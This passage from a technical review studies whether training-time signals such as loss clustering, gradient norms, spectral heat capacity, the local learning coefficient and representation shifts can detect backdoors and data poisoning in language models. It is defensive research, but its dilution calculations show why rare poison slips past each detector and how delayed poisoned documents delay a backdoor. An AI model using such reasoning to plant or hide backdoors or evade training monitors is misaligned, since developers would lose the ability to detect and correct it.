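Clustering tokens by their ordinary losses separated them by digit place, such as hundreds or tens, but did not isolate carrying. POLCA did isolate it, and its best cluster also contained about 74% of the carry tokens that the algorithm had not set aside as outliers. The choice of directions mattered less for finding carries than for finding late breakthroughs. The curvature correction made little difference, since the best cluster was still 94.8% carries without it.

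Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. One cluster, for example, contained places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the losses on two kinds of noun phrase moved in opposite ways, so the changes partly cancelled out. Ordinary loss curves showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

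The experimenters did not plant an event in these runs. Carrying is part of addition, and they labelled the carry tokens by applying the rules of arithmetic. Because they did not insert the skill at a chosen step, they had no known time against which to check the breakthroughs. They compared ways of splitting the loss, not runs with and without an event. They also found the 97.3% cluster by checking the clusters from every direction against the known labels. A developer looking for an unknown backdoor would have many clusters to search and no labels to check them against.

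POLCA, as Kangaslahti and colleagues used it, is also retrospective. It collects directions from the whole run and clusters complete curves, whereas an alarm can use only data from the run so far. Scaling it up would take a lot of computing resources, because it needs frequent checkpoints and repeated estimates of curvature. Kangaslahti and colleagues think that directions that are easier to compute could work for larger models.

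POLCA could also miss rare poison, because it groups only the tokens it measures. In the Wikipedia experiment, it measured 12,600 tokens and ignored clusters smaller than 300. A random sample of 12,600 tokens from the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model would contain 0.02 poisoned tokens on average, and a sample would need about 190 million tokens to contain 300. The method would therefore need another way to get suspicious text into the sample. Its small addition model would still suit a first test with a planted backdoor. Starting at step 5,000, an experimenter could add sums with a trigger and a wrong answer to the training data, include some in the measured set, and check whether they form a cluster that does not appear in a matched run without them.

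### Whether models learn poison early

If poisoned examples are easier to learn than clean ones, their losses should fall first, and a developer could look for examples with unusually low losses early in training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports that, across nine attacks on image classifiers, the loss on backdoored examples dropped much faster than the loss on clean ones in the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the loss on backdoored examples was almost zero after two epochs. It fell faster when the attack was stronger and when the poisoned share was larger, so the pattern is weakest for the attacks that are hardest to notice in other ways.

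Picking out the examples with the lowest losses is not a sufficient defence. The loss curves are averages, and some backdoored examples keep a high loss. A low loss also identifies a backdoored example only once the model has learned it, so an alarm on unusually low losses will tend to come after the backdoor has begun to form. Because of these limits, the 2021 method widens the loss gap between backdoored and clean examples during training, then makes the model unlearn the backdoor.

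The pattern has exceptions even among image classifiers. In *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, models usually learned poisoned examples faster than clean ones. But in some runs with an attack called BadNets, the loss on poisoned examples fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, although the models still learned the backdoor well. A detector that flags only unusually fast learning would have missed those runs.

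For language models, the best support comes from text classification. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) describes experiments with BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned on a poisoned set of film reviews to classify them as positive or negative. The model learned the link between trigger and label significantly faster than it learned to judge clean reviews. The proposed explanation is that the backdoor rule is simpler: its output varies smoothly between inputs, whereas judging sentiment requires finer distinctions, and networks tend to learn smooth functions first.

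In *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (2024), code models learned the trigger's features once training reached a critical point, and they became increasingly sensitive to the trigger as training continued. A detector that watched only the first epochs could miss much of that increase in sensitivity.

The classifiers trained on the same examples many times, so an experimenter could watch the loss on each one fall. A language model in pretraining typically trains on most documents only once, and the training program computes the loss on a document just before updating the model on it. An individual document therefore has no loss curve unless someone also measures its loss at later checkpoints. Since the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' runs depended on the number of poisoned documents seen, an attacker who delayed those documents would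 presumably delay the backdoor too. Whether models learn poison early therefore depends on whether "early" means after few exposures or near the start of the run.

### The gradient norm

The gradient has one slope for every weight, and its norm, the length of that list taken as a vector, measures how strongly a batch pushes on the model. The norm should respond to poisoned examples because their target outputs have low probability under the model. If the model gives the target token a probability q, the size of the gradient with respect to that token's score is proportional to 1 − q, which is close to 1 for an unlikely token and close to 0 for a likely one. This gradient should shrink as the model learns the backdoor.

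The experiments in *Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* rely on a stronger version of this argument, that the gradient becomes extremely large because computing it involves dividing by a probability near zero. This is true of the gradient with respect to the probability. But the division cancels in the step that turns the network's scores into probabilities, so the gradient with respect to the scores is bounded.

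*BackdoorBench* gives some support for using gradients as a signal in image classifiers. Poisoned examples had much larger gradient norms than clean ones at every poisoning rate tested, especially in early epochs. Their gradients probably also pointed in more similar directions, because all the poisoned images had the same target label while the clean images had many different labels. Gradients that point in similar directions cancel less when they are combined in a batch.

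Dilution still applies. If a fraction p of a batch is poisoned, the batch gradient is (1 − p) times the clean gradient plus p times the poisoned one. With poison at 0.00016%, the poisoned gradient would have to be over 6,000 times as long as the clean one to change the norm by 1%. A real poisoned document would arrive entirely in one batch. In a batch of 1,000 documents, its gradient would have to be only about ten times as long as the average gradient of the others for the same 1% change, which is more plausible. But an unusual clean document could cause the same spike, and the spike would show when the document arrived, not when the behaviour appeared.

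Fine-tuning on harmful data leaves a larger trace, because harmful examples often make up the whole training set. According to Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) studied the timing of emergent misalignment and found that the model's behaviour changed substantially later than the peak in the gradient norm, so the peak could serve as an early warning. Truong's summary supports little beyond this order of events, because it does not give the lead time in steps, the number of runs or any comparison with harmless fine-tuning.

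The most important gap is the lack of a comparison with harmless fine-tuning. In runs like Schreiber and Goldstein's on insecure code, an early gradient peak could come from the model learning the coding task, and harmless fine-tuning might produce one just as large. A detector that raised an alarm at the peak would then catch every harmful run but could not tell harmful runs from harmless ones.

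It is also disputed whether the gradient peak predicts a change or marks one that has already happened inside the model. Truong, who offers a theory of such transitions but no new experiments, suggests trying to change the model's alignment at a series of checkpoints and measuring how long each change lasts. If persistence shifts abruptly at the peak, the peak is the transition itself and the later change in behaviour is a delayed symptom, whereas if persistence shifts later, the peak is a precursor. Truong predicts that it will shift later and conjectures that the delay grows slowly with the complexity of the model's representations. If the delay does vary between models, the amount of warning in small experiments will not carry over directly to large ones.

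### Spectral heat capacity

The gradient norm measures the size of the gradient a batch produces. The spectral heat capacity, which Hennick and Corlouer proposed in 2026, measures whether the losses of different examples begin to move together. According to *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, a LessWrong post explaining their preprint, a new skill affects many examples at once, and the optimiser may start moving back and forth along a direction that matters to all of them before it has moved far enough for the skill to work. Their losses would then fluctuate together before the average loss fell.

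The experimenter picks a fixed set of examples, called a probe set, and records the loss on each one at regular intervals. They then compute a covariance matrix over a sliding window of these readings. The matrix contains the variance of each example's loss and a measure of how much each pair of losses varies together. Each of its eigenvalues is the variance along one uncorrelated pattern of change in the losses. The spectral heat capacity is the variance of the eigenvalues.

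If the losses of four probe examples each have a variance of 1 and fluctuate independently, all four eigenvalues equal 1 and the spectral heat capacity is 0. If those losses instead rise and fall in perfect step, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the spectral heat capacity is 3. The participation ratio estimates how many patterns share the fluctuation. It is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares, which gives 4 in the independent case and 1 when the losses move in step.

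The method takes little compute, since it needs only the model's losses on the probe set and a small matrix calculation. The post reports that it gave early warning with almost no tuning in tests on deep linear networks (simple networks whose behaviour researchers can analyse exactly), grokking, the formation of induction heads and emergent misalignment. In essentially all the tests, the researchers already knew that a transition would happen and compared its timing with the spike in the signal. The post describes no runs without a transition, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

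There are two reasons to expect false alarms from the spectral heat capacity. First, one reader of the post asked whether gradual learning would also make one eigenvalue outgrow the others. It should, because losses that decline steadily on many examples over the same window vary together. Second, the spectral heat capacity depends on the size of the fluctuations in the losses. With eigenvalues of 2, 1, 1 and 0, it is 0.5. If every fluctuation doubles, perhaps because the learning rate has gone up, the eigenvalues quadruple and the spectral heat capacity rises to 8. That is higher than in the example where the losses moved in perfect step, even though the losses are no better coordinated than before. The participation ratio would not change, so tracking both numbers might help to rule out this second kind of false alarm.

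The case for early warning also fits planted events less well than natural ones. It relies on the idea from physics that a system approaching a gradual transition becomes less stable, so its fluctuations grow before it changes. In an abrupt transition, the system can jump without that warning, and according to the post, strict early detection is then impossible. When an experimenter starts adding poisoned data at step 60,000, the loss landscape changes at that step, and nothing in the earlier training leads up to it. At best, the signal could respond after the poisoned data enters training and before the behaviour first appears.

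Even then, the spectral heat capacity could respond only if the probe set contained inputs that the backdoor affects. According to the post, the choice of probe examples matters for any method of this kind, and a small random sample may be enough in simple experiments but not in larger ones. For a trigger backdoor, a random sample would almost certainly contain no triggered inputs. A developer who already knew the trigger could add some, but could also just give the model those inputs and check its answers. In that case, the spectral heat capacity would be worth computing only if it rose well before the answers changed.

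## The local learning coefficient as a signal

Very different sets of weights can give the same loss, so a model can reorganise while its loss curve stays flat. The local learning coefficient (LLC) might still change, because it measures how much room the weights have to move before the loss rises. Researchers in singular learning theory have used it to divide training runs into stages. Estimating the LLC is much harder than reading a loss curve, and the reliability of the estimates in large language models is disputed.

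### Volume near a minimum

Suppose a network sits at a minimum of its loss. Pick a small tolerance ε and collect every nearby weight setting whose loss is within ε of the minimum. These settings fill a region with some volume. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the LLC. (In some cases the volume also carries a factor that grows with log(1/ε), which leaves λ unchanged.)

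*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has two weights, u and v, and the loss K = (u + v)². The loss is zero at u = v = 0, and also at u = 0.3 and v = −0.3, because the two changes cancel out. The weights can therefore move along the whole line u + v = 0 without changing the loss. The weights with a loss below ε form a strip around that line, with u + v between −√ε and √ε. Within a circle of radius 1, the strip has an area of about 2.8√ε, which is 0.28 at ε = 0.01 and 0.028 at ε = 0.0001. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 reduces the area by a factor of 10, so λ is 1/2 even though the model has two weights.

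| Loss near the minimum | Fall in area when ε falls 100-fold | λ |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 100-fold | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 10-fold | 1/2 |
| (u + v)⁴ | about 3-fold | 1/4 |
| 0 everywhere | none | 0 |

If the data determine all d weights of a model, as in the first row, its LLC is d/2. Each direction in which the weights can change without raising the loss lowers the LLC, and so does a direction in which the loss rises very slowly at first, as in the third row. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent definition. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance halves. This is why researchers also describe the LLC as a measure of complexity.

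The LLC does not measure sharpness. If the loss were 100(u + v)², the strip would be ten times narrower, but it would shrink at the same rate, so λ would still be 1/2.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. The usual estimator samples weight settings near the checkpoint and measures how much worse they are:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss over the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

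Here n is the number of data examples and β is the inverse temperature. The product nβ controls how strongly the sampler avoids weights with high loss. A common choice is β = 1/log n, which gives nβ ≈ 636 for n = 5,475. If the data constrain the weights only loosely, the sampler easily finds weights with loss almost as low as the checkpoint's, and the estimate is low.

The sampler is usually stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. It works like this:

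1. Start at the checkpoint's weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch and move the weights slightly downhill, by an amount proportional to nβ.
3. Pull the weights back towards the checkpoint, with a strength called the localization, γ.
4. Add a small random number to every weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. Discard the first stretch and average the loss over the rest.

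Researchers usually run several such chains and average them.

The estimate depends on its settings, including nβ and γ. If the loss near the checkpoint is a simple bowl, a direction with curvature μ contributes ½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ). With nβ = 30 and γ = 100, a direction with curvature 100 contributes 0.48, close to the 1/2 in the definition. A direction with curvature 0.1 contributes only 0.015, although the data constrain it too and the definition also counts it as 1/2. In practice, the estimate is a soft count of the directions that are steep enough to matter at the chosen settings. Two teams with different settings can get different numbers from the same checkpoint, so a detector has to keep the settings fixed for the whole run.

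Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Eight chains of 4,000 steps take 32,000 gradient computations for a single checkpoint. Pythia, the public model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, trained for 143,000 batches, so with batches of equal size, estimates at five checkpoints would take more computation than the whole training run. Smaller batches and shorter chains reduce the computation but make the estimate noisier. Ji and colleagues used two chains of 160 to 210 steps with eight strings per batch, which let them compute 49,588 estimates.

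Another difficulty is that the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is probably not at one. Wang and colleagues note that there is no clear way to check. They consider the absolute values of the estimates unreliable for transformers, but think that if one component has a higher estimate than another, its true LLC is probably higher too.

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, analyzes a straight slope with no curvature. The sampler moves downhill and finds weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, so the estimate is negative. It equals −(nβ)² × ‖g‖² / γ, where ‖g‖ is the gradient norm. With nβ = 30, γ = 100 and a gradient norm of 1, the estimate is −9. Poisoned data can raise the gradient norm when it enters training, so the LLC estimate could drop sharply without any change in how freely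 the weights can vary without raising the loss. The developer would then have used a lot of computation to detect a change in gradient norm, which the training program already reports.

### From a curve to stages

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights on ordinary text and estimated its LLC at checkpoints throughout training. They smoothed the LLC curve, computed its slope against the logarithm of training time, and marked a stage boundary wherever the curve levelled off, which divided the run into five stages. The model learned which word fragments tend to follow which in the first stage and common longer phrases in the second. In the third and fourth, it formed the two sets of attention heads that together let it continue a repeated pattern, and in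 the fifth it converged. Runs with other random seeds had similar stages.

The team found these developments by looking for changes in behaviour and structure within stages that the LLC had already marked. This is better evidence than unexplained alarms, but the team still matched the developments to the stages after the fact. The study did not include a planted event or count how often a boundary appeared where nothing had changed.

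Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect stages, though the link between its probability distribution over weight settings and ordinary training remains a conjecture. With n examples, the distribution favours the region with the lowest value of roughly n × loss + λ × log n, where λ is the LLC. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one and an LLC 5 lower. At 1,000 examples, the higher loss adds 10 to the simple solution's total and the higher LLC adds about 35 to the complex solution's, so the distribution favours the simple solution. At 10,000 examples, these amounts are 100 and about 46, so it favours the complex one. The switch comes at about 4,200 examples and brings a drop in loss and a jump in the LLC.

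In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) applied the same reasoning to models that changed their method partway through training. They trained transformers on regression problems drawn from a fixed set of tasks. When the set was neither very small nor very large, the models first approached a general method that works on new tasks, then moved towards memorising the tasks in the set. Their loss on unseen tasks fell and then rose. The LLC estimates supported the explanation that the memorised method was more complex than the general one but more accurate on the training data. A developer might well want an alarm for this change, since it made the model worse at new tasks, but an evaluator testing for backdoors would have to score the alarm as false because nobody had planted the change.

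The stage method is awkward as an alarm for two reasons. A boundary is a pause between changes, so the method can find one only with readings from after the pause. It also measures time on a logarithmic scale, which compresses late training. In the earlier example of a 100,000-step run, the poison entered at step 60,000 and the trigger worked by step 64,000. Those 4,000 steps take up only 1.4% of the logarithmic distance from step 1,000 to the end of the run, and smoothing that suits the early stages could easily blur an event that narrow.

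### When the reward defines the landscape

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the reward the agent gets. They trained an agent to take the shortest path to a goal in a grid. The goal was in the top-left corner in about a third of the training episodes, and in the rest it was equally likely to be anywhere.

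The agent's behaviour passed through three phases. It first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed straight for the top-left region, passing through the goal if it could. Finally, it went directly to the goal, wherever the goal was. At each change of phase, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose sharply. Elliott and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases".

The middle phase resembles a failure that safety researchers worry about, because the agent had adopted a rule that often gets the reward ("go to the corner") instead of the intended goal. The LLC rose when the agent moved on from that rule. If an agent kept following it, the LLC would not rise, and a detector that looks for jumps would miss the failure. Regret changed at the same time as the LLC, so the study also gives no evidence that the LLC would have shown the change earlier than the reward curve.

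This sequence occurred naturally under a fixed reward. A planted objective change would replace the regret function itself, which makes the estimate harder to interpret. The estimate would probably change at the step where the reward switches, before the weights do, because the sampler would be exploring a different landscape. A harmless switch could have the same effect. If a sham run multiplied the reward by 10, the true LLC would stay the same, since the constant does not affect the rate at which the volume shrinks. But with nβ = 30 and γ = 100, the contribution to the estimate from a direction with curvature 1 would rise from 0.12 to 0.38. The developer therefore could not tell from an alarm at the switch whether the new reward favoured different behaviour.

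### A test on Pythia-1B

The hardest test so far checks the estimate against a mechanism that researchers had identified by other means. Ji and colleagues studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, learned to close nested brackets, examining all 154 public checkpoints and all 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLP blocks, which process each position separately). Using only interventions, such as removing a component's output and measuring the effect, they traced the skill to 26 components. When they removed the part of the model's internal state that tracked which brackets were open, its accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left it at about 60%.

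They used SGLD to estimate the local learning coefficient of every component at every checkpoint. They compared the estimates with a measure of the skill, which was how well a simple readout of the model's activations could recover the distance back to the last unclosed bracket. The two curves had a rank correlation of 0.75 over training. Some of this was a shared trend, since many quantities rise or fall steadily during a run. Adjusting for training time and the model's loss reduced the correlation to about 0.60, and adjusting for the size of the weights as well reduced it to 0.46. The changes in the two curves from one checkpoint to the next had a correlation of 0.02.

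A detector needs the last of these correlations to be high. It has to raise an alarm at a particular time, so the estimate must move in the same interval in which the model changes. Two curves that both rise over a run correlate even if they rise at different times. With a correlation of 0.02, we could infer almost nothing about when the skill moved from when the estimate moved.

However, the test may have been too hard. After the early steps, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the readout may change too gradually or too noisily between them for any signal to track. Every other quantity in the comparison also did poorly, and the largest correlation was −0.12, for the model's loss on the brackets. A backdoor that takes hold within a few thousand steps would be easier to detect than a skill that develops over the whole run.

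Ji and colleagues also calculated the Fisher trace, which takes less compute. It measures how much, on average, small random changes to a component's weights change the model's predictions. They compared it with the effect of removing the component, which shows how much the model relies on that component. The table gives the median correlation over the 144 components after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and training time. The last row also adjusts for the Fisher trace.

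| Quantity | Compared with | Levels | Changes between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC estimate from SGLD | Bracket-distance readout | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Fisher trace | Bracket-distance readout | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| Fisher trace | Effect of removing the component | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Count of steep directions | Effect of removing the component | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The Fisher trace's 0.51 can't be compared directly with the LLC's figure, because the two numbers come from different comparisons. Against the bracket readout, changes in the Fisher trace did no better than changes in the LLC estimate. Most of the 0.51 also reflects a trend that the whole model shared. When the researchers paired each component's Fisher trace with the typical removal effect across all components, the correlation was still 0.50. The Fisher trace may therefore help to show when the model as a whole is changing, but it is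 of little use for identifying which component is responsible.

A component's Fisher trace can point to the wrong place, because it can rise when other parts of the network change. Late in training, the trace rose for most components. To find out why, Ji and colleagues swapped in weights from neighbouring checkpoints. They attributed the rise to earlier parts of the network, which had changed each component's input. Changes in the components' own weights alone would have lowered the trace.

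The last row of the table uses the same soft count as the LLC estimate, at a very high setting of nβ and without sampling. It was specific to each component, but its changes had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in the removal effect for the 118 components outside the bracket mechanism and only 0.09 for the 26 inside it, where it mattered most. Ji and colleagues explain that these 26 components became more important by producing stronger output along directions that the data had already pinned down. A count of pinned directions does not measure that growth. The same problem would arise if a backdoor strengthened existing components, such as those that make a model refuse, instead of building something new.

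Redundancy also hides changes. The eight heads in the first layer can compensate for one another. The sum of their Fisher traces followed the effects of removing them one at a time (0.71 for changes) but not the effect of removing all eight (0.03). If several components shared a backdoor in this way, measuring one component at a time could miss it.

These results come from one model and one artificial task. On brackets in natural text, the correlation between a component's LLC estimate and the effect of removing it at the final checkpoint dropped from 0.64 to 0.16.

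### Does the sampler stay near the checkpoint?

The LLC is a local quantity, so the sampler should visit only weights that behave much like the checkpoint. But Ji and colleagues found that, with the settings from their main sweep, the sampler moved the weights about five times their typical size from where they started. The full model's loss on the brackets rose from 1.4 nats to 10.6, nearly the 10.8 nats it would get by guessing uniformly among the 50,304 tokens in its vocabulary.

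At each step, the sampler's random noise was about 100,000 times as large as the gradient term, so the gradient hardly influenced where the sampler went. As a result, the average loss of the samples was roughly the same at every checkpoint, and the estimate for the full model was close to a constant minus the current loss. Its correlation with the loss over training was −0.99, so a plot of it would mostly have shown the loss curve upside down, although the match was much weaker after step 2,000.

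Those settings were unusually loose, so Ji and colleagues repeated the test with the standard software's settings, which pull the weights back toward the checkpoint much more strongly. None of the 48 chains ended close enough to the checkpoint to preserve its predictions. The estimate was also negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, because the sampler partly fine-tuned the model on the small batch of test strings. Ji and colleagues calculated that holding the weights in place would take a localization of about 700,000, compared with 100 in the standard settings. At that strength, the pull overwhelms the loss, and the samples reflect only the noise the experimenter added.

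Other researchers are more confident in the method, mostly on the basis of smaller models. Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training as long as the localization is strong enough. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of matrices and are among the few networks whose LLC is known exactly. Several samplers recovered useful local information in networks with up to about 100 million weights. But linear networks are much simpler than language models, and Hitchcock and Hoogland stress that no theory guarantees the samplers work. The existing proofs assume that the gradient grows at a limited rate away from the minimum, and it grows faster than that even in deep linear networks.

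The two findings are compatible, because a sampler can be accurate in a linear network of 100 million weights and still drift away from the trained weights in a language model ten times that size. A developer using the LLC on a large model therefore can't rely on the benchmark alone, and should at least check how far the loss rises during sampling.

### Proposals for better estimates

Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark suggests that changing the sampler could help. The best of the five they compared was a version of SGLD that adjusts each weight's step size according to the size of its recent gradients, as the RMSProp optimiser does. This stops a few steep directions from determining the step size for all the others.

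Ji and colleagues propose setting the boundary by hand. They draw random nearby weights, keep only those that leave the model's predictions almost unchanged, and count the ones with lower loss more heavily. This guarantees that the measurement is local. But the loss within that boundary was almost exactly quadratic, so the result reflected little besides the curvature. At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates ranked the components in almost the same order as the Fisher trace, with a correlation of 0.997. If that holds in other models, a developer could skip the sampling and compute the Fisher trace directly.

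By contrast, Hoogland and colleagues found that in a small transformer trained on regression, curvature statistics failed to show the stage boundaries that the LLC revealed. Whether the LLC adds anything to curvature may therefore depend on the model and on how far the sampler goes from the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues' data are compatible with this, because the wandering sampler followed the bracket readout in levels and none of their strictly local measures did.

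The ranking also depended on the units used for the weights. Ji and colleagues measured each movement relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix. When they instead used one absolute scale for all weights, the correlation between the LLC estimate and the removal effect rose from 0.64 to 0.86 on the artificial brackets and from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural text. A detector that compares components would also be sensitive to this arbitrary choice.

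Cai proposes a way to handle checkpoints that are not at a minimum. The standard estimate subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, which is the wrong baseline if nearby parameters have lower loss. Under the right conditions, the variance of the loss across samples, multiplied by (nβ)², gives the same answer without a baseline. In practice, researchers compute each sample's loss on a small batch, and differences between batches inflate the variance. Cai's method evaluates every sample on several independent batches, estimates how much of the variance comes from the batches and subtracts it.

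Correcting for batch noise can change the shape of the variance curve. In five small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the uncorrected variance fell between epochs 40 and 100, while the corrected variance reached a low point midway through training and then rose. Batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value at epoch 40. A detector based on the uncorrected curve would have missed this rise, though Cai does not establish what it meant for the networks' behaviour.

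A large gradient also still looks like a change in the LLC with this method. In the straight-slope example where the standard estimate gives −9, the variance gives +9.

### How much a backdoor adds to the estimate

The estimate is an average over data, so it dilutes rare poison just as the loss does. If the experimenter samples on the training mixture, with a poisoned share p, the part of the estimate that comes directly from the poisoned data is

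nβ × p × (average rise in the loss on poisoned data during sampling)

In Souly and colleagues' largest model, p was 0.00016%. With nβ = 30 and a rise of 10 nats, the direct contribution is about 0.0005, a thousandth of the almost 0.5 contributed by a single direction tightly constrained by the data. Raising nβ to 636 increases the contribution to only 0.01. At a dose of 10%, it would be 30 with nβ = 30, as much as 60 tightly constrained directions, so the earlier caution about loss-curve detectors tested at that dose applies here too.

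A toy example shows how poisoning can change the LLC while barely changing its estimate. Suppose the loss on clean text is (u + v)², and the backdoor works when u − v equals 1, so that the loss on triggered text is (u − v − 1)². Without poison, the training loss depends only on u + v, and λ is 1/2. Any amount of poison makes the loss depend on u − v as well, which doubles λ to 1. But with p at 0.00016%, nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the estimate rises only from 0.4959 to 0.4960. For the new direction to contribute half of its full amount, nβ would have to be about 156,000.

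The bound covers only the direct contribution. Learning the backdoor also moves the weights, and the loss on clean text may have a different shape at the new position. This effect has no upper limit tied to p. It is zero in the toy example because the clean loss is completely flat along u − v and the model can move in that direction. In a real network, the backdoor might reuse weights that ordinary tasks depend on, and then the LLC on clean text could change noticeably. The general loss of refusals in Hughes and colleagues' backdoored models suggests that this can happen after heavy fine-tuning. Whether the LLC could detect an unknown backdoor depends on how often this happens with rare poison, which is an open question.

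A developer could avoid the dilution by measuring on different data. Wang and colleagues introduced two refined versions of the LLC for finding out what a component does. The weight-refined version varies only one component's weights during sampling, and the data-refined version replaces the training mixture with a chosen kind of data. In a small language model, they found two induction heads with nearly identical estimates on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher estimate on computer code. The text that the model predicted worst without that head contained more punctuation and special characters than the text it predicted worst without the other, which fits with the head specializing in code.

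The data-refined LLC would avoid the dilution if it were measured on triggered text. In the toy example, the direction u − v would then contribute nearly 0.5. But the developer would already have to know the trigger, as with the probe set for the spectral heat capacity, and could then test it directly.

As a compromise, the developer could split the data by source, which requires no knowledge of the trigger. In the earlier example of a website with 1.6% poisoned text, sampling on that site alone would raise the direct contribution from 0.0005 to about 5. But the developer would need a separate estimate for every source at every checkpoint, each taking thousands of gradient computations, and with so many estimates, some would cross any threshold by chance. Restricting the sampling to single components would also multiply the number of estimates.

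The closest evidence from planted events is about the curvature of backdoored classifiers, and it is mixed. Work from 2024 found that they had sharper loss surfaces, while work from 2025 found only a marginal change in curvature with respect to the weights. Neither result is strong evidence about the LLC, because a loss surface can become much sharper while λ stays the same, as in the example of 100(u + v)². The estimate of λ would probably rise, because it depends on curvature at practical settings, but then curvature alone might be enough to detect the change.

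A small direct test would be more informative. Hoogland and colleagues' 3-million-weight model is small enough to train many times, and its normal LLC curve is already known. An experimenter could add a backdoor after the fourth stage, train a matched run and a sham run alongside, and estimate the LLC at each checkpoint on clean text, the training mixture and triggered text. If the estimate changed on triggered text but not on clean text, the LLC would reveal the backdoor only to someone who already had the trigger.

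## Shifts in internal representations as signals

A developer can monitor what the network computes instead of the loss or the geometry around the weights. For each input, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which is the layer's representation of that input. In Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, each layer represents each token with 3,584 numbers. Two checkpoints can have the same loss and very different representations, so a shift might reveal an event that doesn't show in the loss curve. Recording activations takes only a forward pass, so it needs much less compute than estimating the LLC. However, ordinary training also changes representations all the time, which makes such events hard to detect.

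### Ways to measure a shift

The simplest method is to run the same inputs through two checkpoints and compare the activations. If a and b are the activations for one input at the earlier and later checkpoint, the cosine distance is

d = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the product a · b is 24 and both lengths are 5, so d is 0.04. For b = (6, 8), d is 0 because a and b point the same way, although the straight-line distance between them is 5. Both distances assume that each coordinate plays the same role at both checkpoints. If training rotated all the activations together and the later layers adjusted to match, the distances would rise but the model would behave exactly as before.

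Effective rank needs only one checkpoint. It estimates how many directions the representations of a set of inputs spread over. A common version, RankMe, stacks the activations into a table with one row per input and computes the table's singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, which measure the extent along each direction. Then

pᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + …) and RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, and the values 9, 1, 1 and 1 give about 2.3. The participation ratio of the squares of the same values is about 1.1, so two reasonable definitions of effective rank can differ by a factor of two.

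A probe is a small model trained on activations to predict a known property, such as whether a sentence is in French. Its accuracy at successive checkpoints shows when the property becomes easy to read from them. Probes need labelled inputs, so the experimenter has to know which property to look for. Susceptibilities measure how one component's loss geometry responds to particular tokens, and estimating them requires the same sampling as estimating the LLC.

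Rare poison is as hard to see in these measures as in the loss. Suppose the trigger shifts the activations along a new direction by ten times the standard deviation of an ordinary direction. If a share p of the measured inputs contains the trigger, the shift adds p × (1 − p) × 100 times the variance of an ordinary direction. At a dose of 10%, it adds 9 times that variance, and the backdoor would probably be the direction with the most variance in the data. At the 0.00016% dose in Souly and colleagues' largest model, it adds 0.00016 times that variance.

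### A loss of readable factors

Kakati tested effective rank and similar measures on image encoders. Each synthetic image showed the energy that a simulated particle deposits in a four-layer detector. Apart from random graininess, three factors determined each image: the particle's energy and two coordinates for the shape of the deposit. The encoder, with 0.7 million weights, trained on pairs of images that differed only in their graininess. The objective rewarded similar outputs for the two images in a pair. It also included a term, SIGReg, that pushes the outputs towards a normal distribution and so stops the encoder from giving every image the same output.

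Kakati froze the encoder every two epochs until epoch 20 and every ten epochs after that, and fitted a linear probe for each factor on 4,000 images. He tested the probes on 2,000 other images and defined the encoder's readability as the average share of variance they explained. He counted a run as declining if its readability ended at least 0.07 below its peak, which happened in nine of the ten default runs. In the 28 declining runs he used to compare the signals, the median peak was 0.97 and the median final value was 0.77.

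In 55 of 56 declines across all settings, almost the same combination of the three factors became less readable from the encoders, while other combinations stayed readable. The cause is unknown. No run declined when Kakati made the shapes in each pair only partly alike. Ten masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, also kept their readability on the same images.

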